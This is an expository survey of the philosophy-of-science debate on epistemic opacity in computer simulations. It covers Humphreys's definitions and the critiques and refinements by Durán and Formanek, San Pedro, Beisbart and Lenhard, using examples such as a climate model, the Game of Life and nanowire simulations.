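# Epistemic opacity after Paul Humphreys: critiques and refinements by Beisbart, Lenhard and others

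## Humphreys's definition and the demand to check every step

In the philosophy of science, epistemic opacity is a gap in someone's knowledge of how a process reaches its result. The American philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) introduced the term to the discussion of computer simulation in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), and most later literature either builds on his definition or tries to repair it. Humphreys pointed out that scientists now rely on calculations too long for anyone to follow, whereas philosophers had long treated science as something that humans carry out and analyse for themselves.

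A computer simulation traces, step by step and usually approximately, how a modelled system changes over time. The model is often a set of equations for quantities that vary continuously. Digital computers cannot handle continuous change directly, so programmers divide time (and often space) into small intervals, and the computer calculates each state from the one before. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, uses a climate model of the British Met Office as his running example. In one run, the average sea level in the model may rise by 0.44 metres over some period, and scientists must then decide whether to conclude the same about the real sea. Some philosophers use the word "simulation" only for the running program. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains, apply it to the whole method, from choosing a model to drawing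 inferences from the numbers.

### Two definitions

In his 2004 book, Humphreys wrote that the relation between a simulation's initial and final states is opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps between them. He gave general definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

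An epistemically relevant element is, roughly, a part of the process that one must know in order to know or justify the result. Humphreys gave no general test for identifying these parts. He said they depend on the kind of process, and noted that one mathematician may count a step of a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention.

Opacity in the plain sense is relative to a person and a time, which makes it very common. A program may be opaque to a student until she has studied it for a few months, and most people could not say how a printer binds a book. Essential opacity, by contrast, depends on what kind of being X is, which further study does not change. It is the more philosophically important kind, and Humphreys ascribed it to most processes in computational science.

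Humphreys treated both definitions as part of a wider problem, which he called the "anthropocentric predicament", of how humans can understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed human abilities. In what he called the hybrid scenario, machines carry out part of the science and humans the rest, so the models have to suit human minds as well as the hardware. In the automated scenario, machines do everything, and human cognitive limits no longer matter. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting, but he confined his argument to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. He held that in the hybrid scenario "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a simulation's output, and no group of humans can reproduce that computation in practice. He considered this new in science, disagreeing with Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who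 had denied that simulation raises new philosophical problems.

The obstacle is the number of steps. Suppose a run consists of 10¹² elementary operations. A processor that performs a billion operations a second finishes in about seventeen minutes, while a person who checked one a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years. A million people sharing the work could finish in twelve days, so for a run of this size Humphreys's remark about groups holds only because nobody will organise such a check. With larger machines, even a group of this size could not feasibly do it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one day of computing would take the same million people some 2.7 million years to check.

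A computation can be opaque even if a person could understand each of its operations. In a passage from his 2004 book, quoted in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step, and he granted that it would then become transparent. He traced all opacity in this area to the need for speed. Since humans cannot do without that speed, he concluded that computational science must give up the demand for transparency. He left the question of what should replace that demand for another work.

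### Opacity as a justification that nobody can check

Humphreys did not say what it takes to "know" an element. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) interpreted his definition by replacing its terms one by one.

They begin with the term "process". The events inside a processor form a causal sequence, and nothing in such a sequence is *epistemically* relevant. Since Humphreys speaks of epistemically relevant elements, they infer that the process must be a justification, an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. The argument need not be deductive or written out in a formal logic. The "epistemically relevant elements" are then the steps of this argument, and a process is opaque to X when X does not know all of them.

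Durán and Formanek explain the remaining term, "know", by asking how a person could fail to know the steps. They avoid substituting "has a justified true belief" because philosophers dispute whether justified true belief suffices for knowledge. A person may lack access to the steps, because the machine generates and discards them too fast or because her memory is too small. Or she may have every step in front of her but be unable to check them all against the rules. Knowing the steps therefore means having access to them and being able to survey them, where a justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and checkable in finite time. In the finished definition, a process is opaque to X at t if and only if X at t lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification.

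In Durán and Formanek's definition, "finite" has to mean finite on a human scale, since any program that halts takes a finite number of steps. They accept that the amount depends on the agent. The definition also joins failure to access the steps and failure to check them with "and", as though a person had to fail at both, but their argument needs only one. For example, someone with a complete printout of 10¹² operations has access to all of them but still cannot check them.

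What counts as a step depends on the person too. Someone who knows how a half-adder works (a circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat its operation as a single step. Suppose she also knows the rest of the processor's circuitry and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". Durán and Formanek judge that its execution is not opaque to her, because she can use what she already knows to justify every step. A more complex program is opaque to her when justifying every step would take too long.

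To define essential opacity, they must decide which kind of impossibility Humphreys meant. Logical impossibility is too strong, since a human could survey a trillion steps without contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require an account of human essence, which philosophers have contested since Aristotle, and physical impossibility would require a choice of physical theory. They adopt a common-sense reading instead, on which a process is essentially opaque if nobody can justify its relevant elements with the time, space and mental capacity that humans have. This seems faithful to Humphreys, who elsewhere refused to credit humans with unbounded memory or arbitrarily fast computation even "in principle".

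The idea of surveyability comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s, using a computer to show that each of more than a thousand configurations has a property called reducibility. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the proof is not surveyable, as mathematicians had expected proofs to be. He called a proof surveyable if members of the mathematical community can definitively check it by hand, and no human could check the reducibility of all those configurations in a reasonable time. In the debate that followed, philosophers brought in Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments (Secco and Pereira 2017).

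Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that Appel and Haken had in fact surveyed all the configurations, by using a computer. Beisbart observes that one could say the same about simulations. This has some appeal, since someone who reads a page with spectacles has still read it. But a mathematician who surveys by computer must trust a program whose operations she has not checked one by one. Teller's reply therefore supports the use of the word "survey" but does not explain what entitles anyone to that trust.

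Beisbart summarizes Durán and Formanek's reading as the claim that a process of justification is opaque if and only if people cannot check its correctness by hand. He agrees that most simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks that both this definition and Humphreys's are too narrow. The reading remains in use. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known desirable output in the time available to the decision-maker.

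### Computational reliabilism

Defining opacity as uncheckable justification easily leads to scepticism about simulations. If scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result only when they can survey its steps, and no human can survey the steps of most simulations, then scientists are not justified in believing most simulation results. Durán and Formanek compare these scientists to mathematicians who assert that every composite number has a prime factorisation. Mathematicians have not checked every number but rely on methods such as induction, and a sceptic can then ask what justifies those methods.

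Julian Newman denies that the opacity is unavoidable. He argues that it is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that well-designed modular programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering produces its own opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people who work at another. Modules also do not reduce a trillion operations to a number that a person could check, although they may well help her find mistakes.

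Durán and Formanek instead reject the premise that justification requires surveying the steps. They adapt process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup that an unreliable machine produces by luck does not. In *computational reliabilism*, the process is a computer simulation and the belief is about its results, for instance that they agree with an experiment. On this view, a researcher is justified in that belief if the simulation is reliable, even if she cannot follow its steps.

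Under Goldman's theory, a believer need not show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, where people spend much of their time showing that processes are reliable. They add that a researcher who relies on a procedure to establish that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that procedure. For example, if a model of residential segregation starts from random distributions, its results are worth little when the random-number generator is faulty. They call the outcome a chain of reliable processes and admit that they cannot say where it ends. The sceptic's regress about steps therefore recurs for methods, though there are few enough methods for people to discuss.

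Durán and Formanek name four sources from which a simulation can draw its reliability, of which verification and validation are the strongest. Verification means showing that a simulation solves its model's equations accurately enough. Engineers compare the output with exact solutions where these exist, or refine the grid and check whether the results converge. Validation means showing that the model's results fit the real system, usually by comparing them with measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records Eric Winsberg's objection that the two tasks are hard to separate, since modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors of the numerical method. Beisbart argues that opacity, on Durán and Formanek's definition, concerns whether the output follows from the model. A validated model may still contain faulty computation, so only verification bears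 directly on the steps that nobody can check.

Robustness analysis, the next source, looks for a result that several differently built models share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people with detailed household and contact data, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both used the same initial and boundary conditions. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that a larger share of the population would be infected, by 5–10%, because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Durán and Formanek take the agreement on the peak's timing as good reason to believe that prediction. The agreement does give some support, but models that share initial and boundary conditions can also share an error in them.

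The third source of reliability is simulation techniques' history of successes and failures. Programmers keep the techniques that worked in earlier uses, but this record can mislead when someone applies a technique in a new field. The last source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek call rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts nonetheless choose the assumptions and set the range of results they will accept. Climate science, where validation data are scarce, has to rely on their judgement more than other fields do. Durán and Formanek give no measure of how much reliability any source provides.

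John Symons and Jack Horner give a reason to doubt that anyone can measure a scientific program's error rate by sampling. Such programs contain branching instructions ("if this, do that"), and a typical one has more than 10⁸ possible paths. Errors are not randomly distributed across the paths, so one cannot use ordinary statistics to infer the error rate of the whole program from tests of a part, and testing every path would take too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this argument against computational reliabilism, because if the proportion of correct results is what matters, someone has to be able to estimate it. The objection is strongest against reliabilists who rely only on a success rate.

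In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) puts less weight on success rates. He extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first, technical performance, covers verification and validation, robustness and the history of implementations. The second, scientific practice, covers how well an algorithm embodies accepted concepts and theories, and now includes expert knowledge. The third is social and covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. He now treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across suitable cases, and a good record as only evidence of it. His test case is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Durán calls it unreliable because it contained no concept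 of criminality recognised in social science or law. He concedes that he has no account of how to weigh indicators when they conflict.

Late in life, Humphreys raised a difficulty for reliabilism. One error may be so serious that people should stop trusting an algorithm, even if it barely changes the proportion of correct outputs. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format. Durán replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If a grave error does not recur when researchers run the algorithm again under similar conditions, they may attribute it to bad luck and keep trusting the algorithm. If it does recur, they should look for the indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Nobody could sensibly repeat the Ariane flight,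 but Durán attributes its failure to an incorrect indicator. This diagnosis is plausible, but it came after the explosion, and Humphreys was worried about what people are entitled to believe beforehand.

### Degrees of opacity and the simple pendulum

San Pedro (2020) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which modellers can alter, whereas the discussion so far has treated a simulation as either opaque or not. A person's knowledge of a process can grow, and two people can know different amounts about it at the same time, so it is natural to call the process more opaque to one than to the other. On his account, essential opacity also comes in degrees, but human nature sets a level below which the opacity of some processes cannot fall.

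His example is a weight swinging on a string of length L. If θ is the angle from the vertical and g the acceleration due to gravity, the motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

The sine makes the equation non-linear, and San Pedro has a computer solve it numerically, which on Humphreys's view makes the process essentially opaque to humans. For small swings, however, a physicist knows that sin θ ≈ θ, because the remaining terms of the series θ − θ³/3! + θ⁵/5! − … are tiny. The equation becomes

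d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0,

and its solution, for a weight released at rest from the angle θ₀, is θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t). Anyone with standard mathematics can check each line of that derivation. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, and that simulations are therefore not *necessarily* opaque.

An obvious objection is that the second process is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro answers that it still is one in the broad sense, which includes choosing and simplifying the model. He adds that working out values of the cosine formula also produces a table of numbers, only in fewer steps. This does not fully answer the objection, because the large-angle computation is as long as before and the physicist can now check a different, shorter one. The full equation also has an exact solution in terms of special functions called elliptic functions,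 which complicates the example but helps San Pedro's case. Humphreys accepted that an analytic solution would remove the opacity, and whether a modeller has one available depends on what mathematics she knows.

San Pedro describes a trade-off in which the simplification reduces opacity but increases uncertainty about the model. Replacing sin θ by θ overstates the restoring force by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and by about 21% at 60 degrees. He also considers whether the simplification removes the opacity or only moves it into the expert's judgement that the approximation is safe. For the pendulum, a student can check that judgement with a pocket calculator. San Pedro grants that modellers generally cannot remove the opacity altogether for complex systems, which are the usual subjects of simulation.

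## Beisbart: opacity as difficulty in understanding why a result arose

Beisbart, a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, agrees with Humphreys that simulations contain more computations than anyone could know, but he objects to Humphreys's definition of opacity. Knowing an element of a computation could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, which numbers went in and came out, or whether the result was correct, and each meaning gives a different notion of opacity. He also finds "epistemically relevant" unclear. Humphreys said that relevance depends on the kind of process, but a process has nothing epistemic about it until someone wants to find something out. Tying relevance to the person's own interests does not help, because a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care about it.

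Beisbart also sees a dilemma for Humphreys's definition, which may fail to count simulations as opaque whether one divides them into large pieces or small ones. At the coarsest division, the whole run is one computation that solves some equations. A finer division has one computation for each variable at each moment, and the finest goes down to single additions. Large pieces clearly matter to the result, but there are few of them, and a scientist can read their values from the output. Single additions are too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that every one of them matters. Humphreys himself remarked that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and he compared simulations to instruments, which scientists use without knowing much about how they work.

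Humphreys could answer that every addition matters because an error in any of them might spoil the result. Durán and Formanek's reading supports this answer, because it treats every step as something to check, and nobody can check a whole run by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart grants that this escapes the dilemma, but he thinks it only restates what engineers already knew, that nobody can verify a large program by hand. This objection is weak by itself, since Humphreys may have meant that familiar problem. Beisbart's more serious objection is that the definition takes one cause of our poor access to simulations, the number of steps, and makes it part of what "opacity" means. To show that there are other causes, he needs a simulation that someone has checked completely and that is still opaque to her.

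### Susan and the Game of Life

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a run and has checked every one. Suppose she knows that a variable v exceeds 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v exceeded 0.8 and two other variables exceeded 0.1. Those earlier values may explain why v exceeds 1, but Susan can know all these facts without knowing that some of them explain another, so she may not grasp how the computations are connected. She also cannot tell, just from knowing what happened, what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong in a particular way. She would have to calculate it, or know the model well enough to anticipate it. Philosophers commonly hold that understanding requires both a grasp of connections and an ability to reason about slightly different cases. Susan may therefore not understand the run, and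 in the ordinary sense of the word it is still opaque to her.

The premise about connections is doubtful for neighbouring steps. To check v, Susan has to derive it from the earlier values by the program's rule, and she could hardly do that without noticing which values the rule uses. The premise is more convincing over long stretches, since a reader can verify every line of a long proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Creel argues similarly in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone who could check all of a program's steps by hand might still not understand how they interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed. Anyone able to check a trillion operations could presumably also calculate a trillion new ones from a changed input. But Beisbart only needs checking and counterfactual reasoning to be different abilities, which they are.

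Machine learning offers a loose parallel. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that the designers of a neural network have full access to its training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights, but may not understand how the network learns. For instance, researchers have had to work hard to explain why some networks begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. Unlike Susan, these designers have not checked every step, but more access to the steps would not obviously help them.

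Beisbart argues that philosophers of simulation should care about the ordinary sense of "opaque" because they are engaged in what Rudolf Carnap called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that remains similar to it. Authors who drop the similarity tend to slip back into ordinary usage anyway. Cyrille Imbert, for example, calls a simulation opaque when it combines the work of experts from different fields, none of whom understands the whole, a difficulty that does not come from the number of steps.

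Humphreys himself moved towards the ordinary meaning. In 2017 he and Ramón Alvarado called a representation opaque if humans cannot scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand how it represents a system's states, or the rules that lead from one state to the next. Beisbart objects that a simulation involves several layers of representation, and that it is unclear which of them this definition concerns. He also offers a counterexample, John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A child can learn these rules, so neither the states nor the transitions are opaque on the 2017 definition, but it is very hard to understand why a given pattern develops as it does. For example, the R-pentomino,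 a pattern of five live cells, goes through 1,103 steps before it settles into predictable behaviour, a number nobody could guess from the rules.

The Game of Life also counts against Durán and Formanek's view, although Beisbart does not use it in this way. A person could check the whole history of the R-pentomino by hand on squared paper in a few months. Like Susan, she would then have fully checked a run that she could not explain.

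Alvarado and Humphreys's notion is now used mainly in work on machine learning. Humphreys later described neural networks as "representationally opaque". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this opacity with a loss of control over the networks' outputs, arguing that nobody can tell how such a network accounts for the phenomenon of interest.

### Explaining a rise of 0.44 metres

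An account of opacity that goes beyond unchecked steps has to specify what people fail to know or understand. Beisbart starts from the purpose of a simulation run, which is to find out how a model develops from given initial conditions, and he calls what scientists learn from the run the outcome. In his climate example, the outcome is that the sea level in the Met Office's model, HadCM3, rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The relevant question is why the outcome arose, and Beisbart describes three kinds of answer.

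A *physical* explanation uses physical laws, such as Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits, to derive the hardware's state at the end of the run from its state at the start. One then has to translate the final state into a sea level. A *computational* explanation follows the algorithm from the initial data to the final numbers, assuming that the hardware ran the program correctly, and needs a similar translation. A *representational* explanation stays within the model, where the sea rose by 0.44 metres because the atmosphere and the ocean began in a certain state and obey certain equations, with an exchange between the two once per simulated day. This assumes that the computer solved the equations accurately enough.

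The physical and computational explanations contain far too much detail for anyone to know. Scientists can know the representational one, because they know which initial state and equations they put into the model. It is harder to establish that the computer solved the equations properly, but verification often provides good enough evidence. The scientists do not have to derive the outcome themselves, since they have seen the computer produce it. Beisbart concludes that it is not too difficult to *know* why the outcome arose. But this knowledge is thin, because the same scientists would have given the same explanation for a different number if the computer had printed 0.32 metres.

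Understanding why takes more than this. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who describes it through six abilities. Let p be the outcome and q its explanation. A person who understands why p can

1. follow someone else's explanation of p;
2. explain p in her own words;
3. infer p from q;
4. infer a slightly different outcome p* from a slightly different explanation q*;
5. give the explanation q when told that p;
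6. give the explanation q* when told that p*.

Beisbart treats all but the fourth and sixth as routine for anyone who already knows why p. This slightly understates the difficulty of inferring p from q. The inference is easy only because the scientist has already seen the answer, and nobody could get from HadCM3's equations to 0.44 metres without the computer.

Scientists clearly struggle with the abilities that concern altered cases. Suppose someone changes the cloud scheme, the part of the model that deals with clouds. To say how far the sea would then rise, a scientist would need to solve the equations again. But the equations have no analytic solution, solving them numerically by hand would take too many steps or steps that are too hard, and the processes in the hardware are too complicated to follow. It is just as difficult to say how one would have to change the clouds or the initial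 conditions to get a rise of 0.32 metres.

On this account, the vast number of steps is still an obstacle, but only to understanding at the computational level. A scientist whose grasp of the model let her reliably predict how a change in the clouds would affect the sea would understand the outcome, even if she had never checked any of the arithmetic.

### The definition and its reach

Beisbart calls a particular application of a method opaque to the degree that average scientists in the default setting find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. A method as a whole is opaque to the degree that its typical applications are. In the default setting, scientists have built the experiment or written the program, know the variables and the model, and have just applied the method for the first time. This excludes people who understand a program much better because they have run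 it many times. The word "typical" excludes special cases, such as initial conditions for which the equations have an exact solution.

On Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to someone who has never looked at it. Beisbart requires an obstacle, and so treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. He does not require that understanding be impossible, because then nobody could overcome opacity. Like San Pedro, he thinks that opacity comes in degrees, and that calling something "opaque" without qualification means its degree of opacity exceeds a standard set by the context. Beisbart's definition still refers to what humans find difficult. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in computational methods does not come from the limitations of the people concerned.

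Under Beisbart's definition, a method is opaque when its outcomes are difficult to understand, not when it is merely difficult to carry out. A delicate measurement may take years to set up and yield a number that any physicist in the field can explain. But Beisbart intends the definition for all methods, including experiments, and an experiment can have a baffling outcome for reasons unrelated to the method. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that the electrical resistance of mercury vanishes at about 4.2 kelvin, and physicists had no satisfactory explanation until 1957. By the first clause, this application of an ordinary resistance measurement was extremely opaque, although physicists were puzzled by the behaviour of mercury and not by the method. The second clause limits this problem, since most resistance measurements bring no such surprise. The same problem arises for simulations,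 however. The Game of Life is as puzzling on paper as on a screen, so the difficulty there seems to lie in the model and not in the use of a computer.

### Could scientists simply rerun the model?

Scientists can easily answer counterfactual questions by changing something and running the program again. Climate scientists often start the same model from slightly different initial conditions, and Gregory and Lowe, who reported the 0.44 metres, compared two versions of the Hadley Centre model. If a rerun counts as an inference, scientists do have the abilities that Beisbart says they lack.

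Beisbart replies that reruns take a lot of computer time. He cites an estimate that a low-resolution version of HadCM3 takes about four hours on one particular processor to simulate a month. At that rate, simulating 400 years takes 19,200 hours, or more than two years of continuous computing. Simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. A scientist who cannot get that much computer time cannot make the inference in practice, and even one who can has to wait. Since the definition requires only difficulty, Beisbart considers this sufficient.

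Computing time seems the wrong basis for calling a simulation opaque. If opacity depended on it, faster processors, or many working in parallel, would make the same model less opaque even though nobody had gained any insight into it. Some simulations also take almost no time to repeat. A laptop can run the R-pentomino to its end in about a second, so the time needed for reruns cannot be what makes the Game of Life opaque.

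Another of Beisbart's examples suggests a better reply. Collins and colleagues changed several ocean parameters in their climate model and ran it again, which gave them counterfactual answers. They then wrote that the next stage was to understand why the global temperature had changed so little between versions. Beisbart cites this to show that scientists want the kind of understanding he describes. The example also suggests that people can have counterfactual answers and still not understand them, which is awkward for an account that relies heavily on the ability to give such answers.

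Lenhard holds that people who run a model many times can learn to anticipate what it will do. Beisbart accepts that this reduces opacity, but observes that it again takes many runs and that the insight is mostly qualitative. A scientist may learn that rainfall increases when she raises a certain parameter, but not by how much, which is often what she needs to know. Such practice also teaches her only about changes within the model, not what would happen if the hardware failed or if programmers had implemented the model differently. Requiring that last kind of knowledge looks excessive. Someone who could predict exactly how the sea level responds to every change in the model would understand the 0.44 metres very well, even if she knew nothing about hardware faults.

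One could also exclude reruns on principle, since it seems odd to let people use further simulations as an aid when the question is how well humans understand simulations. Beisbart finds this plausible but does not rely on it, because scientists already run programs to verify them. The deeper issue is who counts as the knower. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, and also Humphreys, have suggested that a person and a machine together may form a single knower. Such a knower could make many inferences that the scientist cannot make alone, so far fewer simulations would be opaque to it. Beisbart leaves open whether to accept this and what opacity would then mean. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, remarks that Beisbart considers only human knowers, whereas Humphreys also allowed for artificial ones. Even if the pair counts as the knower, the scientist may still have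 the answers and want to know the reasons, as Collins and colleagues did.

### Other divisions and later responses

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, *structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. A person can have any of them without the others. Climate modellers who patch their code just to keep it working may no longer know exactly which algorithm it follows. In a balloon-borne telescope, cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data, and someone who knew only the algorithm and the code would struggle to find the error. Creel is concerned with what people know about a program, whereas Beisbart asks whether they can explain an outcome. For a team looking for a fault, her division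 is more useful than a single degree of opacity because it separates faults in the algorithm, the code and the run.

Greif separates problems of complexity from problems of universality. The first arise when a model has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. The second arise because the same elementary operations can serve in a model of almost anything, so a person can understand them perfectly without knowing what the model represents. He compares them to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing by themselves, whereas a single brush stroke in a picture may stand for something. Beisbart's definition does not cover problems of universality, since the outcomes it concerns are facts about the model. This hardly matters for HadCM3, because its builders decided what each variable stands for. It matters more for neural networks, Greif's main example, which produce their own models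 from data.

Few later authors have replied directly to Beisbart, and his definition has been cited more often than disputed. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) place it beside Humphreys's as a broader sense of "opacity" that also covers not knowing which features a neural network uses to classify images. Durán lists Beisbart among those who base opacity on the impossibility of surveying a computation, a position Beisbart had called too narrow. The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* cites Beisbart but keeps Humphreys's definition.

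A similar idea has nevertheless proved useful in astrophysics. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They follow Eric Winsberg in calling these simulations opaque because modellers do not fully understand why a model succeeds in some respects and fails in others, however many steps the computation takes. They think some opacity is harmless if other methods can check the results independently, but they regard this kind as a sign that astronomers have a limited understanding of their models of Sagittarius A*.

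Beisbart (2026) returns to the definition in a later chapter on machine learning, where he sees two ways to clarify the idea. Philosophers can use "opacity" as an umbrella term for the various difficulties people have with machine learning, or reserve it for a more specific problem that does much to explain those difficulties. The second option would bring him closer to the strategy he criticised in 2021, when he objected to putting a cause of the difficulty into the definition.

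## Lenhard: control without insight

Beisbart grants that people who run a model many times learn to anticipate it, though he thinks this takes considerable resources and teaches mostly qualitative lessons. Johannes Lenhard, a German philosopher of science, thinks this familiarity is the main thing scientists gain from opaque models. In *Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard 2005, in print 2006), he accepts Humphreys's claim that simulation models are opaque but argues that scientists can still understand them, in a sense related to control.

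### Landman's gold wire and the stiff lubricant

Lenhard takes his examples from the physicist Uzi Landman, who simulates matter at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre) using molecular dynamics. In this method, the computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats the process. In 1990 Landman and his colleagues reported a simulation in which they brought a nickel tip close to a sheet of gold, and gold atoms jumped to the tip. When the researchers pulled the tip back after contact, it drew out a gold wire about a nanometre in size. Landman told an interviewer that this amazed his group, "because gold is not supposed to do this". Some years later, experimenters confirmed the prediction with atomic force microscopes, which probe a surface with a very fine tip.

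The other simulation modelled a lubricant of long-chain molecules between two sliding surfaces. In a nanometre-sized gap, the molecules formed ordered layers, the lubricant behaved more like a soft solid than a liquid, and friction rose. Landman's group then made the gap oscillate slightly while the surfaces slid. Some molecules escaped into the surrounding liquid and others took their place, so the layers lost their order and friction fell.

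In the lubricant case, Landman found something he could change and learned what would follow, though Lenhard notes that the lubricant he controlled was simulated. In the gold case, the researchers gained a prediction and a recipe for making a gold wire by pressing a nickel tip into gold and withdrawing it. Nobody had derived either result from the laws of quantum physics. Lenhard writes that these laws clearly helped to produce the wire, as did many choices in building and coding the model, but that the relation between the Schrödinger equation (the basic equation of quantum mechanics) and the wire remains opaque. He calls the obstacle a "complexity barrier", meaning that scientists know the laws but can't work out what follows from them because the equations are too hard to solve.

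The lubricant's behavior is less mysterious than Lenhard's account suggests. Landman could see on the screen that ordered layers went with high friction and that oscillation broke up the order. An engineer would accept that as an explanation, and could reasonably guess that other ways of disturbing the layers would help too. Landman had not derived why the layers form from the forces between the molecules, but he had some insight at the level of layers. The gold wire is therefore a better example of success without insight.

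### Feynman's test

Lenhard contrasts his view with a standard that Richard Feynman took from Paul Dirac. By this standard, a physicist understands an equation if she has a way of "figuring out the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it". San Pedro's pendulum can be understood in this way. A student can see without solving anything that a wide swing must take longer than a narrow one, because the simplified equation overstates the restoring force more and more as the angle grows. But nobody could tell just by looking at the equations for a large number of nickel and gold atoms that a wire would form.

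Lenhard's alternative is *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to predict, control and intervene without theoretical insight into the model. He builds on Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that understanding requires both having a theory and being able to use it to derive predictions. Lenhard goes further by letting the ability stand in for theoretical insight where the complexity barrier puts that insight out of reach. He calls the result "a kind of surrogate" for understanding in the established sense, and admits that some will deny that it is understanding at all.

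Feynman doesn't say where the physicist's "way of figuring out" comes from. Someone who has run the lubricant model a hundred times may be able to predict roughly what a faster oscillation will do. She would then pass the test as worded, and she would have some of the ability to handle altered cases that Beisbart requires. She differs from the student with the pendulum once conditions fall outside the range she has tried. The student's reason holds for every angle up to 180 degrees, while the modeller relies on the next case resembling earlier ones. Landman's gold shows the risk, because it didn't behave as experience with gold in bulk had led people to expect.

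### Lenhard's replies to Humphreys

Humphreys wrote that people understand most traditional models because they can divide the process between input and output into modular steps, each acceptable by itself and in combination with the others. He thought that opacity can deprive them of this understanding. Lenhard replies that simulation programs are highly modular, so someone could probably divide the process in an acceptable way. Modellers, however, do not accept a simulation step by step. They adjust its parameters together, run the whole program, look at the pictures, and keep the model if its overall behaviour is reasonable. Lenhard also concedes that people lose understanding by Feynman's test, but he thinks they gain the power to intervene in phenomena, which he counts as another kind of understanding.

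Lenhard concedes a good deal to Humphreys in his point about modules. If scientists accept a model only as a whole, they cannot tell from its division into parts which parts account for its success, and two errors may cancel out. Lenhard himself calls the successful prediction of the wire a "philosophical riddle", because it is unclear what entitles anyone to expect valid results from such a model. He considers further experience with the real world pivotal.

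Korb gives part of an answer in a review of Lenhard's 2019 book, *Calculated Surprises*. By Bayes's theorem, a surprising result strongly supports the simulation if others confirm it independently. Suppose the wire was certain to form if the model was right about gold and nickel, and had a 5% chance of forming otherwise. Finding the wire in the laboratory then multiplies the odds that the model is right by 20. If the wire had an 80% chance of forming even if the model was wrong, the odds would rise by only a quarter. However, the finding gives much less reason to trust the next model than to trust this one.

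### Korb's objection

According to Korb, Lenhard's book identifies four features of simulation, one of which is opacity. The other three are that people can experiment with complex and even chaotic systems, that they can watch a simulation and interact with it in real time, and that they can change a model's structure and parameters, which Lenhard calls plasticity. Lenhard criticises philosophers who look for the novelty of simulation in a single feature, and argues that the combination makes it a new kind of mathematical modelling. The features support one another, because people who cannot foresee what a model will do have to experiment with it, pictures help them see what happened, and plasticity lets them change the model in response.

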